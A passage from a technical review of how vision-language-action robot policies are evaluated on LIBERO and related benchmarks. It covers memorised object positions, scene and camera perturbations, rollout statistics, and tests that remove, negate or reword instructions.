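R = min over c of ( max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖ )

where x(s) is the object's position on the table in stored state s and c is any fixed point. R is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all the stored positions. If a gripper can miss by a distance δ and still grasp the object, then a single remembered point will do whenever R ≤ δ. The target objects in LIBERO-Object have an average R of 0.3 centimetres, compared with 3.1 in Long. Computing R takes no policy and no simulation.

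Allada and colleagues then tested whether a remembered point is enough in practice, using a hand-written pick-and-place controller on the alphabet soup task. The controller received no image or instruction, only the average stored positions of the soup and the basket. It succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts from the stored states, but in only 10 of 30 when they redrew the soup's position from the full 5-centimetre square. When the same controller received the soup's true position at the start, it succeeded in all 30, so the new positions were not harder in themselves.

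The test covers one task with 30 rollouts per condition, and the controller is not a trained policy. A small learned model that predicted the goal position went from 19 successes to 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Allada and colleagues claim only that the stored states would let a VLA exploit the fixed positions, not that any VLA does.

Their last experiment roughly shows how far an object has to move before reaching for a remembered location fails. They shifted the controller's usual grasping point on two tasks, with ten rollouts at each distance. On one task, the controller succeeded in 9 of 10 rollouts with a shift of 1 centimetre, 5 of 10 with 2 centimetres, and none with 4. A test that moves objects by a centimetre could therefore miss a policy that always reaches for the same spot.

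## Moving objects and changing the scene

The behavior needed to pass a perturbation test depends on what the evaluator changes. A dimmer lamp, a new tablecloth or some noise in the image does not affect where the gripper has to go, so a good policy moves as it did before. If someone moves the target object, the gripper has to go somewhere else, and if the arm starts from another pose, it needs a different path. A policy fails if it reacts to an irrelevant change, for example by dropping a cup because the tablecloth is new, or if it ignores a relevant one, for example by reaching for the cup's old position.

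When the camera view changes, the cup stays where it was relative to the robot, so the arm should repeat its movement, but the cup now appears in another part of the image. A policy that still matches places in the image to places on the table as it did before will miss the cup. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) treats camera and robot changes as changes to the relation between the image and the geometry that matters for action.

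A policy can pass a robustness test because it doesn't use the input being changed. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the hand position that the policy receives from the robot. Eight policies succeeded in 93.1% of rollouts with moderate noise and 93.2% without it. For OpenVLA-OFT, they then corrupted the position input completely, and success on LIBERO-Spatial stayed at 97.0%. The policy evidently locates the hand through the cameras. That does no harm here, but the result doesn't show that the policy copes well with bad position readings.

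### Running the test

The basic unit is a pair of rollouts that differ in one respect.

1. Choose the start states in advance and use the same ones with and without the change.
2. Give both rollouts in a pair the same random seed, so that the policy draws the same noise.
3. Change one factor, and try several sizes of change. Include a size of zero, run through the same code, because a failure there has nothing to do with the change.
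4. Confirm that some controller can still do the task in every altered scene.
5. Save the gripper's path and the first object it closes on, as well as whether the task succeeded.
6. Report the number of rollouts and an interval for the difference.

Cui and colleagues vary eleven properties of the robot's setup, such as camera position and table height, at five severities each. For each condition, they run ten tasks from 50 stored start states, for a total of 500 rollouts, and they publish the exact parameters of every episode. Average success falls from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the harshest.

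Testing only one size of change can hide a large difference in how much two factors affect a policy. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 62% of rollouts under the mildest brightness change and 63% under the mildest camera shift. At the harshest of three levels, it succeeded in 61% and 29%, respectively.

Pairing rollouts also reveals changes in outcome that don't affect the overall success rate. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 matched pairs of kitchen rollouts with and without a slight rotation of the camera. The policy succeeded in both rollouts of 55 pairs and failed in both rollouts of 17. It succeeded only without the rotation in four pairs and only with it in another four. The success rate was therefore 59 out of 80 in both conditions, although the outcome changed in a tenth of the pairs.

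### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 rollouts before a change and 40 of 50 after it. The gap is 10 percentage points. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, the usual 95% margin for a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ is

margin = 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50 rollouts each, the margin of error is 1.96 × √0.005, or about 14 points. The interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a serious one.

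Pairing can narrow the interval. Let b be the number of pairs in which the policy succeeds only without the change, and c the number in which it succeeds only with the change. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its margin is

margin = (1.96/n) √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

In the example, b − c must be 5. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, b will be about 9 and c about 4, and the margin is again 14 points. If the same start states tend to be easy or hard in both conditions, b might be 6 and c might be 1, and the margin shrinks to 10 points. For counts this small, it is safer to use an exact sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the pairs with different outcomes at least this unevenly. The most favourable split is 5 to 0, which gives p = 0.06, so 50 pairs can never establish a 10-point loss at the usual 5% level.

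Larger samples can detect much smaller gaps. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) compares two versions of a robot planner on 800 paired episodes. One version solved 121 episodes that the other failed, and failed 74 that the other solved. The 5.9-point gap in success rate is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Accounting for the pairing reduces the margin of error from 4.6 points to 3.4.

*Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a 95% lower bound of 83.2%, according to the same survey. (The simple formula above would give a margin of zero, so it shouldn't be used near 0% or 100%.) Extra rollouts also can't replace extra tasks, since five hundred rollouts of ten tasks provide much less information about an eleventh task than about those ten. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026)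 similarly argues that a claim about unseen objects should be judged by how many objects the evaluator tried.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in October 2025. It alters LIBERO tasks in five ways: the look of the objects (colour, texture or size), their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. The team ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. Position and task changes caused the falls in success rate from above 90% to 0% described earlier. Changes to appearance, wording or surroundings lowered success less, by an amount that depended on the model and the suite. When positions changed, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of Goal rollouts while OpenVLA and π0 never did, a difference that their standard scores had not shown.

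The position test usually swaps two objects. In the Object suite's version, which *RHO* (2026) describes, the named object moves to a spot near the edge of the layout and a randomly chosen distractor takes its old place, so an arm that reaches for the training position grasps the wrong object. *APT* lists an average success rate of 17% for π0.5 on this test, but few individual tasks had a rate near that average. In the per-task results that *RHO* reports, π0.5 succeeded every time with the barbecue sauce, about half the time with the butter, and almost never with the rest.

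In another test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and gave the usual instruction to pick up the salad dressing. The arm reached for the soup and grasped it. They took this, together with the grasp at empty air described earlier, as a sign of rote memorisation. It is weaker evidence than a moved target, because no movement is correct when the dressing is absent, and the training demonstrations never show a robot declining to act. A policy that searched for the dressing and took the closest match would also have grasped the soup. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from a partly overlapping team, repeats these observations but says that they do not by themselves establish memorisation.

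### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, one of which was rewording the instruction. The table lists the other six, with the average loss across all ten models and the success rates of two models.

| Factor | What changes | Average loss (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% unperturbed) | π0 (94.2% unperturbed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Distance, position around the scene, orientation | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
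| Robot start | Initial joint angles | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Sensor noise | Blur, jitter and similar distortions | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new pose for the target | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Changing the camera position or the robot's starting pose lowered success rates most, and several models fell from around 95% to below 30% under one or both changes. This ranking depends partly on the ranges Fei and colleagues chose. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, and nobody can say what change of wallpaper would be equally large. The ranking therefore shows which of these particular changes the models could not handle, but it doesn't measure the factors on a common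 scale.

The layout result combines two changes that had very different effects. Adding objects to the table lowered the success rates of π0 and four other models only slightly, but moving the target lowered them a great deal. Both changes make the picture unfamiliar, but only the second changes where the arm has to go. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models had learned where the targets usually stand rather than how to recognise them. This explanation is plausible, though success rates alone can't show that the arms went to the old positions.

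Tests with cameras blacked out help explain why lighting mattered so little to some models. With all cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the scene camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts, using the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera sits close to the object, so changes in lighting affect its picture less. The same design is more fragile without it. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with no wrist camera lost 27 points under changed lighting instead of 11, and 79 points under a changed camera view instead of 37. A policy that tolerates changes to one camera's picture may therefore be relying on the other camera.

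Fei and colleagues then combined changes in pairs. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. They measured the interaction as a covariance between the two changes among successful rollouts, which simplifies to

Δ = ( s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁ ) / ( s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁ )²

Δ is negative whenever s₁₁ is lower than s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀. For example, if a policy always succeeds in the original scene and succeeds 80% of the time under either change alone, Δ is negative when it succeeds less than 64% of the time under both. OpenVLA-OFT's Δ was consistently negative in tests with 2,000 trials per combination. Passing a separate test for each change therefore doesn't guarantee success when both changes occur together. This interaction is also a practical reason to change one factor at a time, because a failure after two simultaneous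 changes can't be attributed to either one.

### Newer policies

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 84.6% of all tasks, whereas Fei and colleagues measured 53.6% for π0. Magassouba (2026), in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, lists π0.5 at 86.0% under layout changes and 76.6% under changed starting poses. Camera and robot changes are still the hardest factors. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports that six recent models average 58% under camera changes and 60% under robot changes.

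LIBERO-Pro2.0, from October 2026, covers 42 kinds of change, 22 made before the rollout starts and 20 during it. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each suite. The policies' success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% without changes, and their average success rates under changes made before the rollout ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%. The most useful comparison for finding shortcuts is between moving the target and swapping two objects. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, included below, build on models that predict how a scene will develop.

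| Policy | Object: moved | Object: swapped | Goal: moved | Goal: swapped | Long: moved | Long: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 100.0% | 96.7% | 73.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% | 86.7% |
| π0.5 | 88.3% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 76.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 73.3% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 3.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 50.0% | 3.3% | 56.7% | 13.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 30.0% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
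| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA succeed in about 98% of standard rollouts and fairly often when the target is moved, but they mostly fail when objects are swapped. MolmoAct2 and π0.5 do much better, and on the Long tasks they handle swaps better than moves, so a swap is not simply a harder kind of move. The percentages rise in steps of one sixtieth, which suggests that most cells in the table are based on about 60 rollouts of two tasks, so small differences mean little.

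"Success under swaps" measures different things on different benchmarks. π0.5 scores 57% on the Object swaps here and 17% on the Object swaps of LIBERO-PRO, which use all ten tasks and other arrangements. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, an ICML 2026 paper, tries to reduce this confusion with LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that states how each test departs from the training data. It separates familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. π0.5 was the best policy tested, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

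Policies do even worse when the target moves during a rollout. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 averaged 73% success over the four suites when the target had moved before the start and 50% when it moved during the approach. Cosmos Policy went from 64% to 22%. Executing only part of each action chunk before observing the scene again hardly helped, so the delay between observations doesn't seem to be the main cause. Across five policies and five kinds of mid-rollout change, average success was 21.6% with whole chunks, 24.1% with half of each chunk, and 19.2% with an eighth.

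### Other explanations for a failure

A policy can fail such a test for reasons other than a shortcut. The new position may be out of reach. The policy may locate the object correctly but lack the skill to pick it up there. Or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted the policy in some general way. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

Reachability is the easiest to check, because one success by any controller proves that the task can be done. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports a system that solved 493 of 500 Object swap episodes in LIBERO-PRO, so those layouts can be solved. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, 16 of 17 policies had success rates of 18% or lower when an obstacle was on the way to the target in the Object suite, but LingBot-VA succeeded every time.

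When every policy fails a test about equally, an evaluator should suspect the test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* combines a change in the size of an opening with a change of colour. Five policies succeed between 70% and 99% of the time under either change alone, but only between 9% and 13% of the time under both. The paper presents this as evidence that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations. But solving one of the eight tasks would give a success rate of 12.5%, so each policy may have solved one task almost every time and the other seven never. That would also happen if seven of the combined tasks were impossible. The team reviewed its 1,648 single-change scenes by hand six times but describes no such review for the combinations.

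It is harder to rule out that a policy fails because it lacks a skill the new scene requires. *RHO*, whose title refers to a coding agent that controls a robot, solved only 12.2% of LIBERO-PRO's Object swaps, although its vision models still located the moved target with high confidence. The low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the system looked in the wrong place. *APT* reports that its policy often followed the instruction correctly in the Goal swaps but then failed to avoid an obstacle. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using* (2026) adds that a swap can change the best order of grasps and the direction of approach. Both of its policies scored 0% on five swapped tasks, which could result from recall or from an inability to plan the new sequence.

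A partial remedy is to move the target to a spot where another object stood in training, which the arm has already learned to reach. A more thorough one is to supply the correct location and see whether success returns. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) does this by guiding three VLAs with the simulator's true state, using the same 50 start states for every condition. If a policy succeeds only with this guidance, it had the skill but was heading to the wrong place.

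Disturbing the image without moving the target is the natural control for the effect of unfamiliar images. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, when irrelevant objects moved during the rollout, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy each succeeded in 97% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 95%. When the target moved, their success rates were 50%, 22% and 5%, respectively. The target and the irrelevant objects may not have moved the same distance, but a general sensitivity to rearranged scenes can't explain a difference this large.

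Magassouba trained four small policies on the LIBERO demonstrations, giving them the true position and orientation of every object from the simulator instead of images. They succeeded in 89% to 94% of standard rollouts but only 0.3% to 27.7% of rollouts with LIBERO-PRO's swaps. With no images involved, the fault must lie in how the policies turned positions into movements. They may have memorised trajectories or extrapolated badly to combinations of coordinates missing from the demonstrations. A fifth policy, which used object positions relative to the hand, succeeded in 74.7% of rollouts with the same swaps. These networks are tiny compared with a VLA, but their results show that exact object positions are not enough to prevent the failure.

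The remaining ambiguity is mostly about where the arm went, and failure records often lack the detail to resolve it. *RoboAware* (2026) classes 29.8% of its failed rollouts as unstable grasps and 16.7% as problems with contact or insertion, but cannot assign a cause to 37.7%. An evaluator who has saved the gripper's path can count how often the gripper first closed on the requested object. Clumsy grasps affect this measure, called Reach, much less than they affect task success.

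### Tests on real robots

On a real robot nobody can restore a start state exactly, and each rollout takes a person's time. To deal with this, a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. They grouped the rollouts by starting arrangement, randomised the order of the policies within each group, and did not tell the operators which policy was running. Published perturbation tests on real robots are usually smaller.

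*RoboSnap* (2026) applies simple physical changes one at a time: moving the object about 10 centimetres in a fixed direction, adding cubes and fruit to the table, turning off the room light, laying a tablecloth, moving the camera, or starting the arm from another pose.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) reports tests of π0.5 on two real tasks, moving a cucumber and handing over a flower, with ten trials per task and condition. Across both tasks, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials normally, 12 of 20 under a coloured light that cycled 1.5 times a second, 9 of 20 on a checked tablecloth, and 7 of 20 with a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot next to the cucumber. The margin of error on each drop is about 25 percentage points, so it is uncertain which change hurts most, but the drop from similar objects is clearly real. The correct movement stays the same under all three changes. A policy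 that does well under altered lighting and backgrounds in simulation can evidently still do badly under them on a real table. The carrot may be a harder distractor than the random objects in LIBERO-Plus because it resembles the target.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests policies on real robots from camera positions absent from training. On a task with a headphone stand, a policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and one trained to act consistently across views succeeded in 14 of 30. The second policy succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid. The headphones need fine alignment, and a new viewpoint can make their depth hard to judge. The lid is larger, and its hinge constrains the movement. Some of the headphone failures therefore probably occur because the new view lacks necessary information, which better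 grounding couldn't recover from that image.

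## Removing or changing the instruction

An evaluator can also leave the scene alone and change only the instruction. This can fairly easily show that the text affects behaviour, but showing that the effect comes from the text's meaning is much harder. Deleting the instruction is the easiest test and proves the least. The most demanding tests use instructions that a policy can follow correctly only by working out what the words refer to.

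### Running the policy without an instruction

In a null-prompt test, the policy receives an empty instruction instead of the real one. Grant and colleagues ran this test on five VLAs. The table gives success rates with the instruction, then without it. The null-prompt figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 rollouts each, and those for OpenVLA-OFT from 50.

| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
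|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – | – |

Performance drops most on Goal because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that uses only the image cannot fit all ten sets of demonstrations, so training pushes the network to use the text. In Object, where the scene identifies the task, using the text does little to lower the training error.

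Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA score about 10% on Goal, which is what they would get by guessing the task. π0.5 and GR00T score lower, so the empty prompt probably disrupts their movements in addition to leaving the task unspecified.

The Object results range from 96% to zero, even though the scene reveals the task equally to every policy. SmolVLA failed all 500 rollouts. In a smaller test, it scored 0 out of 12 with prompts that were empty, one token long or irrelevant, and 11 out of 12 with the true instruction. Such a collapse shows only that the policy needs something about the usual text, so these results don't establish that SmolVLA follows its instructions and OpenVLA-OFT does not. A policy could collapse because it understood the request and no longer has it, or because it runs only when it receives a string familiar from training. The network might also malfunction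 because it never had to act without an instruction during training.

For another SmolVLA checkpoint, trained on the simulated tabletop benchmark MetaWorld, removing the instructions lowered success only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks, but from 62% to 41% on hard ones. SmolVLA's total dependence on instructions in LIBERO is therefore not a fixed property of its architecture.

The size of the drop also varies between studies. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested official LIBERO checkpoints without an instruction. π0.5 succeeded in 56.6% of Object rollouts, compared with 31.6% in Grant and colleagues' study, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 83.2% of Spatial rollouts, compared with 58%. The results were closer on Goal, where both models scored between 5% and 12% in both studies. One difference between the studies is that Grant and colleagues started all π0.5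 rollouts of a task from the same stored state. Null-prompt scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

### Nonsense and generic commands

An empty prompt changes the length of the input as well as its content, so Grant and colleagues also replaced each instruction with function words totaling the same number of tokens. On Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 150 rollouts with this filler and 139 of 150 with the real instruction. The corresponding counts were 3 of 100 and 91 of 100 for GR00T, and 6 of 30 and 30 of 30 for OpenVLA-OFT. On five Object tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 0 of 50 rollouts with the filler and 46 of 50 with the real instruction. The filler results are close to those with an empty prompt, so the shorter input was not the main cause of the failures with an empty prompt.

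*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests π0 with a generic command such as "do something", which is ordinary English but doesn't identify a task. π0 succeeded in 29.2% of rollouts on Spatial, 43.4% on Object, 2.2% on Goal and 30.2% on Long. When Fang and colleagues gave π0 no language, it succeeded in 28.0%, 26.8%, 3.4% and 15.6%, respectively. The generic command seems to preserve more of π0's ability on Object and Long, though the figures come from different teams.

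If a policy completes a task after receiving nonsense in place of the instruction, it didn't need the instruction's meaning in that scene. Failure is less informative because either the missing information or the strange input could have caused it.

### Negated instructions

A negated instruction is fluent and keeps every word of the original request, but reverses its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%). With the ordinary instruction, it succeeded in 26 of 30 (86.7%). The difference is only three trials, so there's no reason to think that the negation helped.

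The result shows that π0.5 doesn't reliably act on the whole meaning of a sentence, but not which part of the sentence, if any, the policy used. A policy that responds to the words "alphabet soup" and one that responds only to the scene would both behave as usual. The demonstrations also never show a robot declining to act, and negation is very rare in robot instructions generally, so π0.5 had little opportunity to learn the correct response. An instruction such as "pick up the soup, not the butter" would be a fairer test, because the correct response is a movement the policy has learned.

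### Rewording the instruction

Paraphrasing the instruction doesn't change the correct movement, so if success falls, the policy depends on the wording. If success doesn't fall, the policy may have interpreted both versions correctly or used neither.

Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the LIBERO instructions for LIBERO-Plus. Some rewrites added irrelevant conversation, others replaced object names with common-sense descriptions, and others changed how much reasoning the instruction required. The ten models they tested lost 25 points on average, less than under any other kind of change except a new background. The losses ranged from 14.0 points for a version of OpenVLA-OFT to 49.7 for the original OpenVLA.

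For OpenVLA-OFT, they thought keyword matching was an unlikely explanation because replacing the keywords with descriptions made little difference. When they removed the instruction altogether, success on Object hardly changed. They concluded that the model largely ignores language and behaves like a policy with only vision and action. They also report that success fell significantly only on Long. Fang and colleagues later contradicted this, finding that OpenVLA-OFT without instructions still scored 85.0% on Long but only 10.0% on Goal, as expected from the design of the suites.

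A year after LIBERO-Plus, Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, reported what looks like the opposite problem, that small changes in wording can make a policy fail. They searched for instructions that request the same thing but differ by a single edit, and ran π0.5 on each from 50 start layouts. The policy succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. They also tested a version of π0 that had been trained on several phrasings of each task. It placed an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of rollouts when the instruction specified a purple eggplant, and in 8% when the instruction left out the colour.

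Watts and Cui searched for large effects, so these examples aren't typical of how much changing a word hurts performance. They tested 426 candidate pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests. They estimate that about 21 would look significant by chance, but chance can't explain a fall from 100% to 2%.

In other paraphrase tests, the drop in performance varies widely between models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports six models that score within 1.6 points of each other on standard LIBERO. On LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, the same models score from 51.2% to 82.2%. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus ranks fourth on LIBERO-Para, so robustness to changes in the scene doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in wording.

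*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) reports similar problems in three world-action models, which are robot policies built on models that predict how a scene will develop. The experiment compares two equivalent ways of describing where an object should go. One wording led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often than the other. When the task was to put mustard to the right of a box, the better wording worked in 20 of 24 runs and the other in two. The wordings differ in both the order of the objects and the vocabulary for the relation, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

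### Measuring whether the policy needs the sentence

To separate robustness from inattention, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave policies the training instruction of a different task from the same suite. They left the scene and the success condition as they were, so a policy that still succeeded had not needed the correct instruction. Unlike an empty prompt, the wrong instruction is normal text of a kind that the policy knows. They define the language share of a policy's success as

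share = ( s(correct) − s(wrong) ) / s(correct)

where s(correct) and s(wrong) are the success rates on the original task under the two instructions. A share of 0 means that the policy succeeds just as often with the wrong instruction, and a share of 1 means that it never does. The share is an upper limit on how much the policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also actively send the arm elsewhere.

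For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 2% on Object and 100% on Goal. It still retrieved the right item 96% of the time when given the wrong name in Object, and picked the right bowl 74% of the time when given the wrong instruction in Spatial. π0.5 had shares of 27% on Spatial, 67% on Object, 100% on Goal and 39% on Long. The original OpenVLA had shares of at least 97% on every suite, including Object, where it could have recognised the task from the scene. Whether a VLA ignores language therefore depends on both the policy and the suite.

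Li and colleagues then reworded the instructions, which lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 15.6 to 38.0 points, depending on the suite. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a measurable loss only on Goal, of 10.4 and 7.2 points. Much of their success on the other suites didn't depend on the instruction, so the lack of a measurable loss there isn't evidence that they understand paraphrases. On Goal, all of their success depended on the instruction, and they still followed about nine rewordings in ten, so whatever they learned about the text tolerates a fair amount of variation.

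An author who checked the 240 paraphrases judged that 78 changed the task, although a language model had approved them. Excluding those 78 left each estimated drop in performance within its original margin of error. Evaluators should still have people check paraphrases, since a policy shouldn't be penalized for responding correctly to a different request.

### The sentence as a lookup key

The LIBERO-Plus and stove results are compatible if a policy uses the instruction as a lookup key. Under this hypothesis, training links each familiar instruction to a movement, and new text triggers that movement if its internal representation is close enough to that of the familiar instruction.

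When the scene is enough to select the movement, rewording or removing the instruction has little effect on performance, as with OpenVLA-OFT on Object. When the scene allows several movements, the policy needs wording it can match to one of them. "Hot plate" can fail in that case even though a person would understand it. A negated instruction still triggers the task because it contains all of the original wording. SmolVLA's score of zero without an instruction also fits this explanation, if its LIBERO checkpoint needs the wording even in scenes that allow only one task.

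Some of the evidence for this account comes from which rewordings lower performance. Li and colleagues found that OpenVLA's performance dropped less when a paraphrase more closely resembled the training instruction, with a correlation of 0.36 for surface similarity and 0.47 for sentence-embedding similarity. Human judgements of whether the paraphrase kept the same meaning had zero correlation with the drop. On Spatial, swapping individual words lowered OpenVLA's performance by 14.8 points, spelling and capitalisation errors by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0.

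Object names seem to matter especially. LIBERO-Para's paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by about 33 points, three times the drop from Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which kept every reference to an object. According to Li and colleagues, LIBERO-Para attributes most of the larger drop to changes in the words for objects.

The loss also depends on what the policy trained on. Watts and Cui gave π0.5 deliberately convoluted instructions. Success fell from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data and from 52% to 48% on other LIBERO tasks, where they could not distinguish the difference from noise. Single edits had significant effects in 44% of the pairs from fine-tuning tasks and 5% of the rest. A policy with a general understanding of instructions would probably not become more fragile on the tasks it had practised.

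To test the cause more directly, Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on its own Spatial demonstrations, with several wordings for each task. The 38-point loss disappeared. A control model given the same amount of training on the original wording still lost 32 points, so the varied wording made the difference. The retrained model's language share stayed at 97%, which means it hadn't become robust by ignoring the instruction.

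OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 follow most paraphrases on Goal, which rules out the simplest version of the account, that the policy needs an exact match. Watts and Cui report a π0.5 task on which "fire up the stove" succeeded 100% of the time and "turn on the stove" only 6%. The second phrase is standard LIBERO wording, so familiarity alone can't explain the results. Perhaps the familiar phrase triggered a movement suited to a stove in another training scene, while the unusual one left the policy to act on the image. This is a guess, and Watts and Cui leave the cause to future work.

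Poor performance on a new task can also be partly due to the wording of the instruction. Watts and Cui searched for the phrasing that worked best with π0 on each of 12 tasks. With the standard instructions, tasks whose nouns all appeared in the training language had a 21-point advantage over the others. With the best phrasings, the advantage shrank to 3 points. The policy evidently had much of the skill needed for the unfamiliar tasks, but the standard instructions did not elicit it.

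A policy that uses the instruction as a lookup key could retrieve a complete movement, or it could retrieve an object category and then find a matching object in the image. Paraphrase tests can't distinguish between these, because the correct movement is the same as in training.

### Requesting another object in the same scene

A stronger test is to request a different task that the robot could do in the same scene. A policy that relies on the scene will still do the original task, so the test can show what the policy did wrong as well as that it failed. Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the success condition, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and in the rollouts they examined, the arm still tended to do the original task.

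LIBERO-CF, the benchmark in *When Vision Overrides Language*, does the same on a larger scale. Its 50 tasks use familiar LIBERO layouts with instructions that never or rarely accompanied those layouts in the fine-tuning data.

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects that were only part of the background.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that request a different object.
- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
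- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that did not appear in fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues count how often the gripper touches the requested object and how often it touches the object from the layout's original training task. This is a looser measure than Reach. The gripper can touch both objects in one rollout, so the two percentages in a cell can add up to more than 100%.

| Policy | CF-Spatial: requested / original | CF-Object: requested / original | CF-Long: requested / original | CF-OOD: requested / original |
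|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% / 84.7% | 2.0% / 99.6% | 4.0% / 62.9% | 6.0% / 87.3% |
| π0 | 70.9% / 37.1% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 18.0% / 72.4% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% / 61.3% | 11.4% / 68.8% | 51.6% / 58.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% |

Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of rollouts and the original training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Both policies therefore usually performed the wrong task competently. A lack of skill with the new object might explain why a policy fails to grasp it, but not why the policy completes the original task instead.

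π0 has a much lower overall success rate than π0.5 without any instruction, yet it touched the requested object more often on CF-Spatial. A policy that needs its instruction more may also be easier to redirect with a new one, though the two models differ in other ways, and π0.5 did better on the other three suites.

Fang and colleagues then removed the original training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and task success from 20.0% to 40.0%. So in many of the earlier failures, the policy could respond to the request, but the presence of the familiar object diverted it. Fang and colleagues also use LIBERO-CF to evaluate a guidance method that strengthens the instruction's influence.

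These failures are consistent with π0.5's success on Goal, where it chooses among ten tasks in one scene, because every combination of instruction and scene in Goal appears in its training data. LIBERO-CF tests new combinations, and a policy that has only learned which movement goes with each familiar combination has no learned movement for them. According to Li and colleagues' summary of Hou and Zhao's *LangGap* (2026), π0.5 largely ignores the instruction when each layout in the data comes with only one task.

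Grant and colleagues changed only the name of the target object in π0.5's instructions and compared the hand's final position. They found no significant effect in any of three suites, and concluded that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to direct the hand. But every task in the Object suite ends at the basket, so the hand could finish in the same place after picking up different items. The first object the gripper touches would be a better measure.

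### Instructions that need knowledge or reasoning

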